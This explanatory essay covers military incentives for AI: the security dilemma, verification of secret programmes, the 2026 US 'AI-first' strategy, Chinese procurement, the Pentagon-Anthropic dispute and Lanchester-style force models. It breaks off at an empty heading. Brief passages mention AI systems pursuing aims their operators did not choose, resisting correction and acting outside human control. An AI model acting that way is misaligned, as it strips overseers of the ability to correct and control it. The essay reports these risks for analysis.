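# Military incentives for AI: attack, defence and the problem of secret state programmes

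## What is the problem with military AI and secret programmes?

Military artificial intelligence is the use of AI by armed forces and intelligence services in weapons, intelligence analysis, operations against computer networks, and planning. Governments have negotiated limits on weapons for more than a century, and some of those limits have held. AI is hard to limit in the same way for three linked reasons. Armed forces have strong motives to build advanced AI. A system that helps a state defend itself will often help it attack as well. And a limit on AI is unreliable if violations are unlikely to be detected, which may be the case when a government can hide the work.

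States could manage any one of these problems without the others. If defensive systems looked different from offensive ones, states could permit the defensive systems and watch for offensive ones. If satellites could detect every programme, a state could agree to a limit and see whether its rivals complied. With all three problems, a government that would prefer limits may still build military AI because it cannot tell whether its rivals are building it.

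"Dual-use" refers here to two overlaps, one between defence and attack and the other between civilian and military work. The second is already close. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) points to weapon systems that run on models first developed for civilian purposes. Civilian advances then become militarily important, and governments may restrict the movement of researchers, research and AI services to keep an advantage.

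### What an AI programme needs

Building an advanced model takes compute, algorithms, data and skilled people. Compute is processing power, measured in operations (FLOP) or chips. During training, computers pass data such as text, images or sensor records through a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights, measure the error in the output, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. Training a frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The algorithms are the network's design and the method for training it. People with experience at that scale choose the method and fix what breaks. James Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, lists access to talent, data and compute among the factors that increasingly determine how competitive a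 country's armed forces are.

Algorithms and data are much easier to hide than chips, which are made in factories, sit in buildings and draw electricity. Someone can carry algorithms or data across a border on a disk, and can even carry algorithms in their head. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given result, so a fixed limit on chips becomes less restrictive over time.

A finished AI model is a file of weights, which anyone with access can copy at almost no cost while leaving the original in place. By contrast, each nuclear warhead needs its own enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes an industrial plant to produce. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide range of domains, might be expensive to develop, but that copies would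 be cheap and could spread quickly. This undermines some familiar methods of arms control. Inspectors who watch a state dismantle a warhead know that it has one fewer, but a state that deletes a model in front of them may still have another copy on a drive in a safe. Running a model also takes chips, so a thief with the file and a few servers could use the model's abilities but could not run a million copies at once.

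### The security dilemma

States can end up in an arms race even when none of them wants to attack. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) became the standard account of why. No higher authority enforces states' promises, so each state looks after itself. The security dilemma is that many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. Before the First World War, for example, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid a rival's coast, stop its trade and isolate its colonies, whatever the British intended.

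Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 that illustrates this reasoning. It considered a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia built one, Russia would gain an offensive advantage. If both built, each would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

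How severe the dilemma is depends on two variables. One is the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of attacking successfully compared with the cost of defending against that attack. Jervis divides it into a question about money and a question about timing. The money question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack. To use invented figures, if all forces on both sides could be used to attack and fifty cents offsets a dollar, a rival's extra $100 million leads to a reply of $50 million, then $25 million in return, and the whole race adds up to $200 million at most. If offsetting a dollar costs $1.50, each reply is larger than the last and the race has no natural end. The timing question is whether, given the forces that already exist, striking first is better than waiting. If it is, a crisis can lead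 to war even when both governments wanted to avoid it.

The other variable is distinguishability, or whether outsiders can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. When they can, states content with the status quo can recognise each other, and others get warning of an aggressor's plans from the weapons it buys. A treaty can also ban offensive weapons and allow defensive ones. Jervis thought distinguishability was more powerful than a defensive advantage, because a clear difference between the two kinds of force nearly abolishes the security dilemma, while a defensive advantage only eases it.

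Together the variables produce four cases.

| Who has the advantage? | Can outsiders tell defence from attack? | What follows | Example from Jervis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | No | Peaceable states arm like aggressors, and crises reward the first to strike | Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it |
| Defender | No | The dilemma persists, but states can usually be secure without gravely threatening others | Most of history: forts, backed by armies and mobile guns that could also advance |
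| Attacker | Yes | States can arm without threatening others, but aggression may succeed | Nuclear-missile submarines on both sides, and an effective way of hunting them |
| Defender | Yes | Peaceable states have no reason to buy offensive arms | Europe before 1914, as its weapons really worked |

The submarine example is hypothetical, and Jervis thought it unlikely. It works because missiles on submarines are mainly for retaliation and are of little use for finding or sinking other submarines. A state that wanted to disarm its rival would need separate anti-submarine forces, and the rival could see it acquiring them.

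Europe's leaders before 1914 misjudged the military technology of their time. Bismarck's quick victories had convinced them that attacking worked, so they expected the next war to be short and feared that whoever mobilised first would win it. But trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Leaders who wrongly believe that technology favours attack can therefore start a war that they would have been less likely to start if they had understood the technology. Governments planning around AI systems that nobody has built yet have little more than beliefs about whether those systems will favour attack or defence.

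People have long disagreed about whether offensive weapons can be distinguished from defensive ones. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought a weapon was one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, answered that some weapons clearly belong in each category even if the line between them is blurred. Jervis mostly agreed with Simon and used mobility as a rough test, since a fort cannot occupy another country's land. But he conceded that anti-aircraft missiles, which can only hit planes that come within range, made Egypt's 1973 attack on Israel possible by protecting the battlefield from aircraft. The mobility test works poorly for software, because a model that finds flaws in a state's own networks so that engineers can fix them can also find the same flaws in a rival's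 networks.

Jervis himself also came to stress that the security dilemma explains conflict only between states that would be content to leave things as they are, and some states are not. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, Gavin recalls his astonishment when he realised that Jervis was arguing, in a later article, that it had not caused the Cold War. If rivals in AI want to dominate one another, reassurance will not end the race, and a treaty will need another basis.

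### Secrecy, verification and enforcement

Jervis argues that the security dilemma is driven most strongly by the fear of keeping to a bargain while the other side breaks it. A state that can survive a rival's cheating can risk trusting it and wait for clear evidence before reacting. Americans disagreed on this point when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough margin to remain safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought that a Soviet lead would make catastrophe all but certain. Secrecy in AI raises the same issue because it determines how long a violator can work before others can respond.

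Secret state programmes can be classified or covert. The content of a classified programme is secret, but its existence may be known. For example, a defence ministry might announce an AI contract and publish the budget but keep the design secret, which need not break any rule. The existence of a covert programme is hidden, usually because the programme does break a rule. A state might agree to a limit on training compute and then exceed it in an undeclared data centre. Other states know where to look for a classified programme and want to learn what it contains, but they may not know that there is a covert programme to look for. A classified programme can also hide a covert one, because a military site that is closed to inspectors for legitimate reasons is a convenient place to break a treaty.

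Verification and enforcement are separate tasks. Verification is gathering evidence that a party is keeping to agreed rules, and enforcement is what others do to prevent, stop or punish a violation. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, also listed monitoring techniques separately from compliance mechanisms, and found that the technology for gathering intelligence had advanced well beyond the laws and institutions for regulating it. A treaty can lack either. The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification mechanism, and Kirk Bansak (2012) described this gap as a source of pressure to find other ways of making biotechnology transparent. In North Korea's case, enforcement has been the problem. It has tested nuclear weapons openly, so other states have ample evidence of them, but those states have not made it give them up.

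The usual American standard for good verification is named after the arms negotiator Paul Nitze and the secretary of state James Baker, according to The New Atlantis. Under Nitze's part, verification is effective if a state can detect a violation in time to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Baker added that it should also detect patterns of small violations that pose no immediate danger. Verification need not catch everything under this standard, but it has to be fast, and how fast depends on how quickly a violator gains something that others cannot take back.

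### The question in early writing on AI

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) described a debate over regulating generally intelligent software. Some writers wanted regulation to slow its development so that there would be time to make it safe. Others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat such regulation, sometimes citing the failures of nuclear counter-proliferation. The paper examined how far the nuclear comparison holds. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems would design their own successors and progress would become too fast for people to supervise.

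Early authors agreed that armed forces would want AI but gave different reasons. In *Accelerating AI* (2010), the law professor John McGinnis pointed to the growth in US Predator drones, from ten in use in 2001 to 180 at the end of 2007, and expected robots to do most of the fighting within about 25 years. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) thought drones would not upset the balance of power, because a state slightly behind in drone warfare could still protect itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But if AI greatly accelerated weapons research, a rival a few months behind might be many generations behind in technology, and the leader might then be able to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so major powers have been years apart before. The argument depends on AI accelerating research enough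 to turn a short delay into many generations of technology. In 2025, contributors to Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* were still debating whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities into more hands.

McGinnis was the most pessimistic about whether a ban could work. International institutions could not reliably verify a ban even on nuclear weapons, McGinnis argued, though a bomb needs substantial infrastructure and relatively few technologies. Strong AI, meaning machines with a general human capacity for thought, could arrive by many routes, and "Artificial intelligence research can be done in a garage." McGinnis concluded that a treaty would restrain the states that obeyed it and strengthen the worst of the others, so the United States should fund research into safe AI and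 keep building military robots. The garage remark dates from 2010, when colleges could do leading work in the field. Training a frontier model now takes more chips than a garage could hold. A footnote in the same essay is more relevant today. It cites the view that better algorithms had for decades mattered as much as the steady growth in the power of chips, which is a reason to doubt that monitoring hardware alone would be enough.

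Shulman and Armstrong saw the same obstacles but drew a less final conclusion. In their view, AI research needed only skilled people and computing hardware, so verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring of both across whole countries. Enforcement would be harder too. Other states can punish a nuclear violator after the fact, but a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion might be strong enough to ignore sanctions, in which case verification would not have come "in time". They also thought states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because an accident during development could threaten everyone, including the winner. Early AI systems might help police an agreement. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Shulman's suggestion that machines could serve as treaty inspectors able to communicate only about violations, which would let them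 examine a site without revealing its other secrets.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* argues that governments will probably come to dominate AI in the long run, but that a private group might stay hidden long enough to finish its work. Better state surveillance makes that less likely.

Sotala and Yampolskiy collected arguments on both sides of whether secret programmes would defeat a treaty limiting AI. They cite the economist James Miller, who held that secret programmes could be so easy to run that most states would violate a treaty they all had an interest in keeping, and that a state losing the race might even consider a nuclear first strike. A limit could also backfire, since one country's restraint increases what another stands to gain by developing the technology first. On the other side, they note that cutting-edge research tends to need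 major investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might detect. They also cite the writer Gwern Branwen's argument that progress in computing depends on a small number of expensive chip factories that no one could build in secret. They supported regulation in general, though they were unsure which kind would work, because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. Miller and Branwen disagree largely about how many chips, how much money and how many people a dangerous programme needs, and how much of that an outsider can see.

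## Why do military planners want advanced AI?

Military planners give several reasons for wanting AI, some better supported by evidence than others. Armed forces already use AI to sort intelligence and rank targets. They are also planning for systems that nobody has built, because the first state to build one might gain a lead that rivals could not close. A state that mainly wants the tools it already has could accept a limit on new frontier models, but a state that expects a decisive lead from them has a reason to break that limit.

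### The American strategy

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, sent senior officials and commanders a six-page AI strategy that ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Staff were to redesign their work as if current AI had been available when they first set it up, rather than simply add AI to it. Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the effort, each with a single person in charge, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration due within six months.

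| Project | Area | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Fighting | Elite units and technology developers test new ways of fighting with AI and against it |
| Agent Network | Fighting | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps, help manage battles, from planning a campaign to striking a target |
| Ender's Foundry | Fighting | Faster simulations, linked to weapons development and to operations |
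| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Turning technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | Replacing fixed deterrent postures with pressure that changes as events do |
| GenAI.mil | Administration | Commercial frontier models for three million military and civilian staff |
| Enterprise Agents | Administration | A standard way to build and deploy agents for office work |

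Hegseth described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". He wrote that the department had to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Alignment usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth did not estimate either risk, name a rival or say how far behind the United States any rival was.

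Much of the memorandum is about removing delay. Military users should get the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and Hegseth made this a primary criterion for buying models. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification, along with contracting and hiring, among the policies that could be "blockers". Officials must measure how fast projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions, but he ordered no separate measure of how often systems fail. A classified annex covers further initiatives.

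The Pentagon depends on commercial developers partly because they have so much money. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, puts US private investment in AI at more than $100 billion in 2024, not counting much of the spending on data centres. The Pentagon's entire budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. According to the paper, private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country.

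The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, became law three weeks before Hegseth's memorandum. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including ones that approach or reach AGI. It must also assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, devise ways to defend against their use of it, and consider how people could override such systems. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

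The public can now see less of the office that runs the Pentagon's AI work. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and the Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not mean that the Pentagon has built superintelligence, which usually means AI far beyond human ability. Vincent (2026) reported in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office also redesigned its website, which by late November named only its chief and his deputy. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and for combining intelligence. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, objected that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail". Congress and the troops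 who use the software need to know who is accountable for it. Rivals also lose information and may assume the worst.

### China and other powers

Chinese doctrine divides modern military development into three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, and "informatisation" connected them through digital networks. The third stage, "intelligentised" warfare, uses AI throughout a force to interpret information, support commanders and direct unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said this form of war was on the horizon.

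In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington drew on thousands of AI-related purchasing documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, published over three years. In August 2025 one unit asked for a system built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another request was for a DeepSeek system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions, and a further document concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

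The PLA also wants American chips. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for them between 2023 and 2026. In one, from May 2025, a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which US export rules restrict. Sixteen H100s can run or adapt an existing model but are far too few to train a frontier model. This fits McFaul and Bresnick's view that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's best models. The armed forces then buy these models or download the open versions.

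A request for bids is good evidence of what a unit wants, but it does not prove that the unit received the system or that the system worked. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public documents cannot show how widely the PLA uses AI or American chips. They also wrote to persuade Congress to tighten chip controls. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, has argued that security concerns would prevent the PLA from relying on American hardware. The documents show that PLA units do ask for it, which contradicts him on that point, though many of the documents also require domestic technology.

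*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and finds that Chinese experts worry about shortages of military data, weak networks and inadequate testing. Some doubt that commanders can trust systems whose reasoning they cannot follow. American planners who assume China has no such problems are probably overestimating how fast it can adopt military AI.

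Other governments have given similar reasons. Vladimir Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Britain's Strategic Defence Review of 2025 called for a "digital targeting web" by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons so that forces can strike sooner. Singapore has turned to automation partly because it relies on conscripts and its very low birth rate will leave fewer people to call up.

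### What planners hope to gain

The best-supported motives are faster decisions and better intelligence analysis. Satellites, drones and intercepted messages produce more material than analysts can read, and a model can search and summarise it and suggest what deserves attention. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*, citing sources who spoke to The Washington Post, reports that the US military's Maven system, which had Anthropic's Claude model embedded in it, used classified data to help identify and rank targets during the 2026 campaign in Iran. This shows that commanders found the system useful enough to use in combat, but not whether their choices of target were better as well as quicker.

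Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could do more for intelligence than sort documents, by working out secrets without anyone stealing them. A model might infer a government's plans from its past behaviour, or rediscover a weapons technique from physics. People have rediscovered secrets before. The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography, a way of exchanging secret messages without first sharing a secret key, and kept it quiet for years before academics independently discovered and published it. Anne Neuberger, a security expert quoted by Pruet and colleagues, saw the same ability as a danger to American forces, since an enemy could find them from patterns in how they operate.

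Cheap mass means fielding large numbers of inexpensive weapons instead of a few expensive ones. The number of human pilots limits how many drones a force can fly at once, and software that lets one person direct a group would loosen that limit. Swarm Forge and the PLA's request for an unmanned vehicle cluster suggest that militaries are pursuing this. Drones are a proven technology, and Pruet and colleagues take Ukraine as evidence that unmanned systems can undermine old assumptions about how well large weapons platforms survive. Large swarms that coordinate themselves in combat are still more a plan than a proven capability.

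AI may also make up for scarce staff, both in offices and in combat. GenAI.mil gives military personnel a choice of commercial models, and Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that it had three major ones by the end of August 2026. Translation, paperwork and routine analysis are civilian uses too, so this motive isn't specific to war. To benefit, though, people have to change how they work. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mostly on "the assimilation process", and compared a force that cannot adopt AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

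Planners can fear being second even if none of these tools works well. Pat Fitch, deputy director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said in the same interviews that "the most important thing is to get there first". According to McFaul and Bresnick, many Chinese strategists argue that whichever force develops and adopts AI better will have the advantage in future wars. Hegseth's memorandum would give a Chinese planner the same reason to hurry that the PLA's purchasing records give American analysts. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described, and each side can point to real activity by the other.

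The hope of a decisive lead depends most heavily on forecasts. Pruet and colleagues illustrate it with submarines, which carry nuclear missiles safely only because they are hard to find. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, ten years of work would then produce a century of progress at the old pace. Before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines first deployed, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level once expected when that submarine retired. The factor of ten is an illustrative assumption, and nobody has measured such a speed-up in military research.

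Even steady improvement in AI could produce sudden military advantages. Pruet and colleagues give the example of a trap, a situation in which a move looks attractive until its consequences appear several steps later. If the bad outcome appears at step eight, a side that can plan six steps ahead will fall into the trap, and improving to seven steps will not help. A side that can plan eight steps ahead will avoid it, and may be able to set traps of that depth for a rival that can plan only seven. Logistics in war has many such situations, where moving supplies to meet one threat exposes a force to another.

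Whether progress is smooth or abrupt also affects the state that is behind, which can either wait or attack the leader's AI programme before the lead becomes decisive. In a simple calculation, attack looks worthwhile if *p* × *L* > *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, *L* is what the weaker state would then lose, and *C* is what it would lose by attacking, including through retaliation. With invented values of 100 for *L* and 20 for *C*, waiting is better as long as *p* is below 20 per cent. If an attack would succeed only half the time, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Gradual progress keeps *p* and *L* low, and Pruet and colleagues conclude that the weaker state then has little reason to attack. But governments have to estimate *p*, and they can act on a wrong estimate of the future, as Europe's governments did in 1914.

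RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, describes dangers of AGI as well as possible advantages. Two of the five problems could tempt a state to build it: a sudden "wonder weapon" and a broader shift in the sources of national power. The other three are mainly dangers: non-experts might become able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems might act as agents outside human control, and the race itself might make war more likely. A state that pursues the first two also increases these dangers.

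Most current military uses of AI could continue under a ban on training more powerful models, because armed forces could keep running the models they have. Hegseth's 30-day rule complicates the distinction between current uses and the demand for more advanced AI, since it ties even office software to the newest release. A government is unlikely to build a secret data centre to get better translation, but it could do so because it fears a rival's lead or hopes to gain one itself.

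### The case against haste

Critics of rapid adoption, including Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University, worry first about unreliable systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), they argue that AI systems now filter the information commanders receive and rank their options. A commander can formally make every decision and still choose from a list that a model has narrowed badly. Enemies could exploit this by corrupting the data. Annett and Giordano add that competition makes organisations less willing to spend time on evaluation, so the pressure to deploy a system also makes it harder to find out whether it is ready.

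A military AI system can also cause escalation even when it works perfectly. The experts whom Pruet and colleagues consulted feared that AI would leave less time for decisions in a crisis and make it politically easier to go to war. If two forces both respond in minutes, people have little time to discover that a warning was mistaken. Loss of control is harder to assess, since it concerns systems that pursue aims their operators did not choose and resist correction. Congress took the possibility seriously enough to ask the AGI committee about human override.

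Planners who favour speed reply that caution can also get people killed, because a force with poor intelligence or slow decisions may lose people whom better software would have saved. They also expect to learn by using the systems. Hegseth wanted AI in operators' hands, with feedback "within days not years", and some of the officials who spoke to Pruet and colleagues thought that leaders would not understand the technology without direct experience. Those interviews are limited as evidence because OpenAI chose the interviewees and sells AI to the Pentagon. But not all the officials were enthusiastic. Jack Shanahan, a retired air force general, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

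The argument for learning by use is convincing when mistakes are frequent, visible and do little harm. A bad translation, for example, is an annoyance that a user can report. The argument is much less convincing for failures that occur only in a nuclear crisis or when a clever enemy deceives the system, because daily use may never produce those conditions and the first real case could be disastrous. Hegseth's memorandum weighs delay against imperfect alignment without distinguishing between these kinds of failure. Planners could slow the schedule for systems that affect the use of force and lose little of the benefit they can already demonstrate in administration and analysis.

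### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

The demand for speed and freedom of use led to an open conflict between the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude in connection with military operations since 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But in his memorandum, Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by mid-February the Pentagon was pressing four leading AI developers for similar terms.

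On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Trump and Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks. Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the Pentagon's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after criticism of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

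Pentagon officials argued that a supplier must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports Amodei's answer that the exceptions covered broad areas of use, not operational decisions. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) supported the government in court, arguing that officials accountable to the public should set the terms of war and that companies should not hold a veto. That is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not by itself explain why other contractors should have to stop dealing with Anthropic.

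Federal courts reached opposite conclusions in two cases. In August, California judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the company's designation as a supply chain risk was "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) called the government's record for its actions "slim". But on 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain by two votes to one, under a 2018 procurement law.

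The appeals court majority relied partly on how Claude behaves. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions Anthropic trains into the model had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed about whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation then under way. The majority found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. During the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description also fits the models that replaced Claude. Hegseth had accepted the risk of models misbehaving by accident, but not a model whose developer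 had deliberately ruled out some lawful tasks.

In early October, Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), carrying a BBC report, said that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved the intelligence work in Maven to other models. The change took about seven months from the removal order of 6 March. One developer's refusal therefore delayed and inconvenienced the armed forces but did not deny them the capability, because competitors were willing to supply it. Such a limit would hold only if all the leading developers agreed to it or a law required it.

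Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. Vincent (2026) reported in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* that seventeen former US officials backed the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to the request, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

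## Does AI favour attack or defence on the battlefield?

AI has no single effect on the balance between attack and defence, because armed forces can add it to almost any weapon or task. Black describes it as a family of general-purpose technologies whose military effect depends on organisation and doctrine as well as on the machines. *Swords and Shields*, by Zachary Kallenborn, gives examples of AI helping each side. Swarms of cheap drones may overwhelm air defences and clear a path for crewed aircraft, but AI may also help the same defences shoot the aircraft down. Land and sea mines, which are very simple autonomous weapons, help to hold territory, while some loitering missiles hunt for radars so that an attack can get through.

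Kallenborn suspects that unreliable machines favour the defender, who can arrange the surroundings to confuse them. In Syria, Russia's Uran-9, an uncrewed combat vehicle, struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away. Its sensors and weapons were also useless while it was moving, which matters more in an attack than in an ambush. Defensive machines may also be cheaper, since they can stay in one place on ground their owners know. On the other hand, a government that risks fewer of its own soldiers may be more willing to start a war.

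It may also matter who adopts the technology first. Paul Scharre (2026), of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, gives the example of aircraft carriers. Britain was the first to innovate with them but had fallen behind Japan and the United States by the Second World War, partly because it had put the air force in charge of naval aviation. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, identifies eight bottlenecks that the American armed forces must get past to adopt autonomous drones.

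"Attack" can mean taking territory or destroying things from a distance. A weapon can make the first harder and the second easier, as cheap drones seem to do.

In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND divided the problem into four competitions: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. They think AI could eventually help the defender in the cyber competition. They call their work a "preliminary assessment", and it relies more on models and historical cases than on tests of AI in combat.

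### Quantity against quality

The United States has long preferred a few excellent weapons to many adequate ones. RAND finds that AI shifts the advantage towards numbers. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* explains the reasoning. An autonomous aircraft needs no ejection seat, life support or pilot training, and its owner can store it for years like a missile. RAND estimates that a robotic fighter similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie would cost 4.7 times less than a crewed Chinese J-20.

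The argument uses a model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. Two forces of sizes *A* and *B* shoot at each other. Each unit destroys enemy units at a rate that measures its quality, *a* for the first force and *b* for the second. The first force loses units at the rate *bB* and the second at the rate *aA*, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the fight. A force's strength is therefore its quality times the square of its numbers. Numbers are squared because a larger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more targets.

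A force of 1,000 units of quality 4 has a strength of 4 × 1,000², or 4 million. A force of 2,000 units of quality 1 has a strength of 1 × 2,000², which is also 4 million, so the two would wipe each other out. If the second side had 2,500 units, its strength would be 6.25 million. It would win with 2.25 million of that strength left, which is about 1,500 units, because 1,500² is 2.25 million.

RAND's historical example is the Messerschmitt Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51 Mustang. By the square law, three times as many Mustangs as Me 262s would have cancelled that advantage. RAND treats nine to one as probably about the largest quality advantage a side can expect over a sophisticated opponent. At that ratio, 950 simple drones (950² = 902,500) would beat 300 superior jets (9 × 300² = 810,000).

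The price estimate matters because choosing quantity over quality used to mean spending more overall. If a drone costs 4.7 times less than an expensive aircraft, the same budget buys 4.7 times as many drones, and each aircraft would have to be about 22 times (4.7²) as good as a drone to match them.

The square law assumes that every unit can find and shoot at the enemy throughout the battle, that units on the same side are identical, and that nobody retreats or receives reinforcements. When terrain forces units to fight one at a time, as in a narrow pass, a side's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The 1,000 better units would then have a strength of 4,000 against 2,000 and would win. Range and speed can also change the result, since drones that cannot catch a jet cannot take part in the fight.

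Lanchester also assumed continuous fire, in which many shots each do a little damage. Davis (2025) points out in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that drones instead arrive in salvos, as missiles do, and that the defender can intercept them. Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain, developed equations for this kind of combat. In a simple version, the number of ships lost equals the number of accurate missiles that get past the defences, divided by the number of hits needed to disable a ship. Suppose there are four ships, each able to intercept five missiles, and two hits disable a ship. A salvo of 20 accurate missiles does no damage, but a salvo of 28 gets eight through and disables all four ships.

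Cheap autonomous drones make the extra eight easier to afford. They also weaken Lanchester's case for concentrating forces, because Hughes found that a weaker but dispersed fleet could destroy a stronger one if it fired effectively first.

RAND's claim that AI makes it cheaper to field forces in large numbers is plausible, though the exact saving depends on an aircraft that is still experimental. The claim does not settle whether attack or defence benefits, because either side can buy drones. *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, also from RAND (Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the United States could use drones to deter or defeat a major power with larger forces.

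### Hiding against finding

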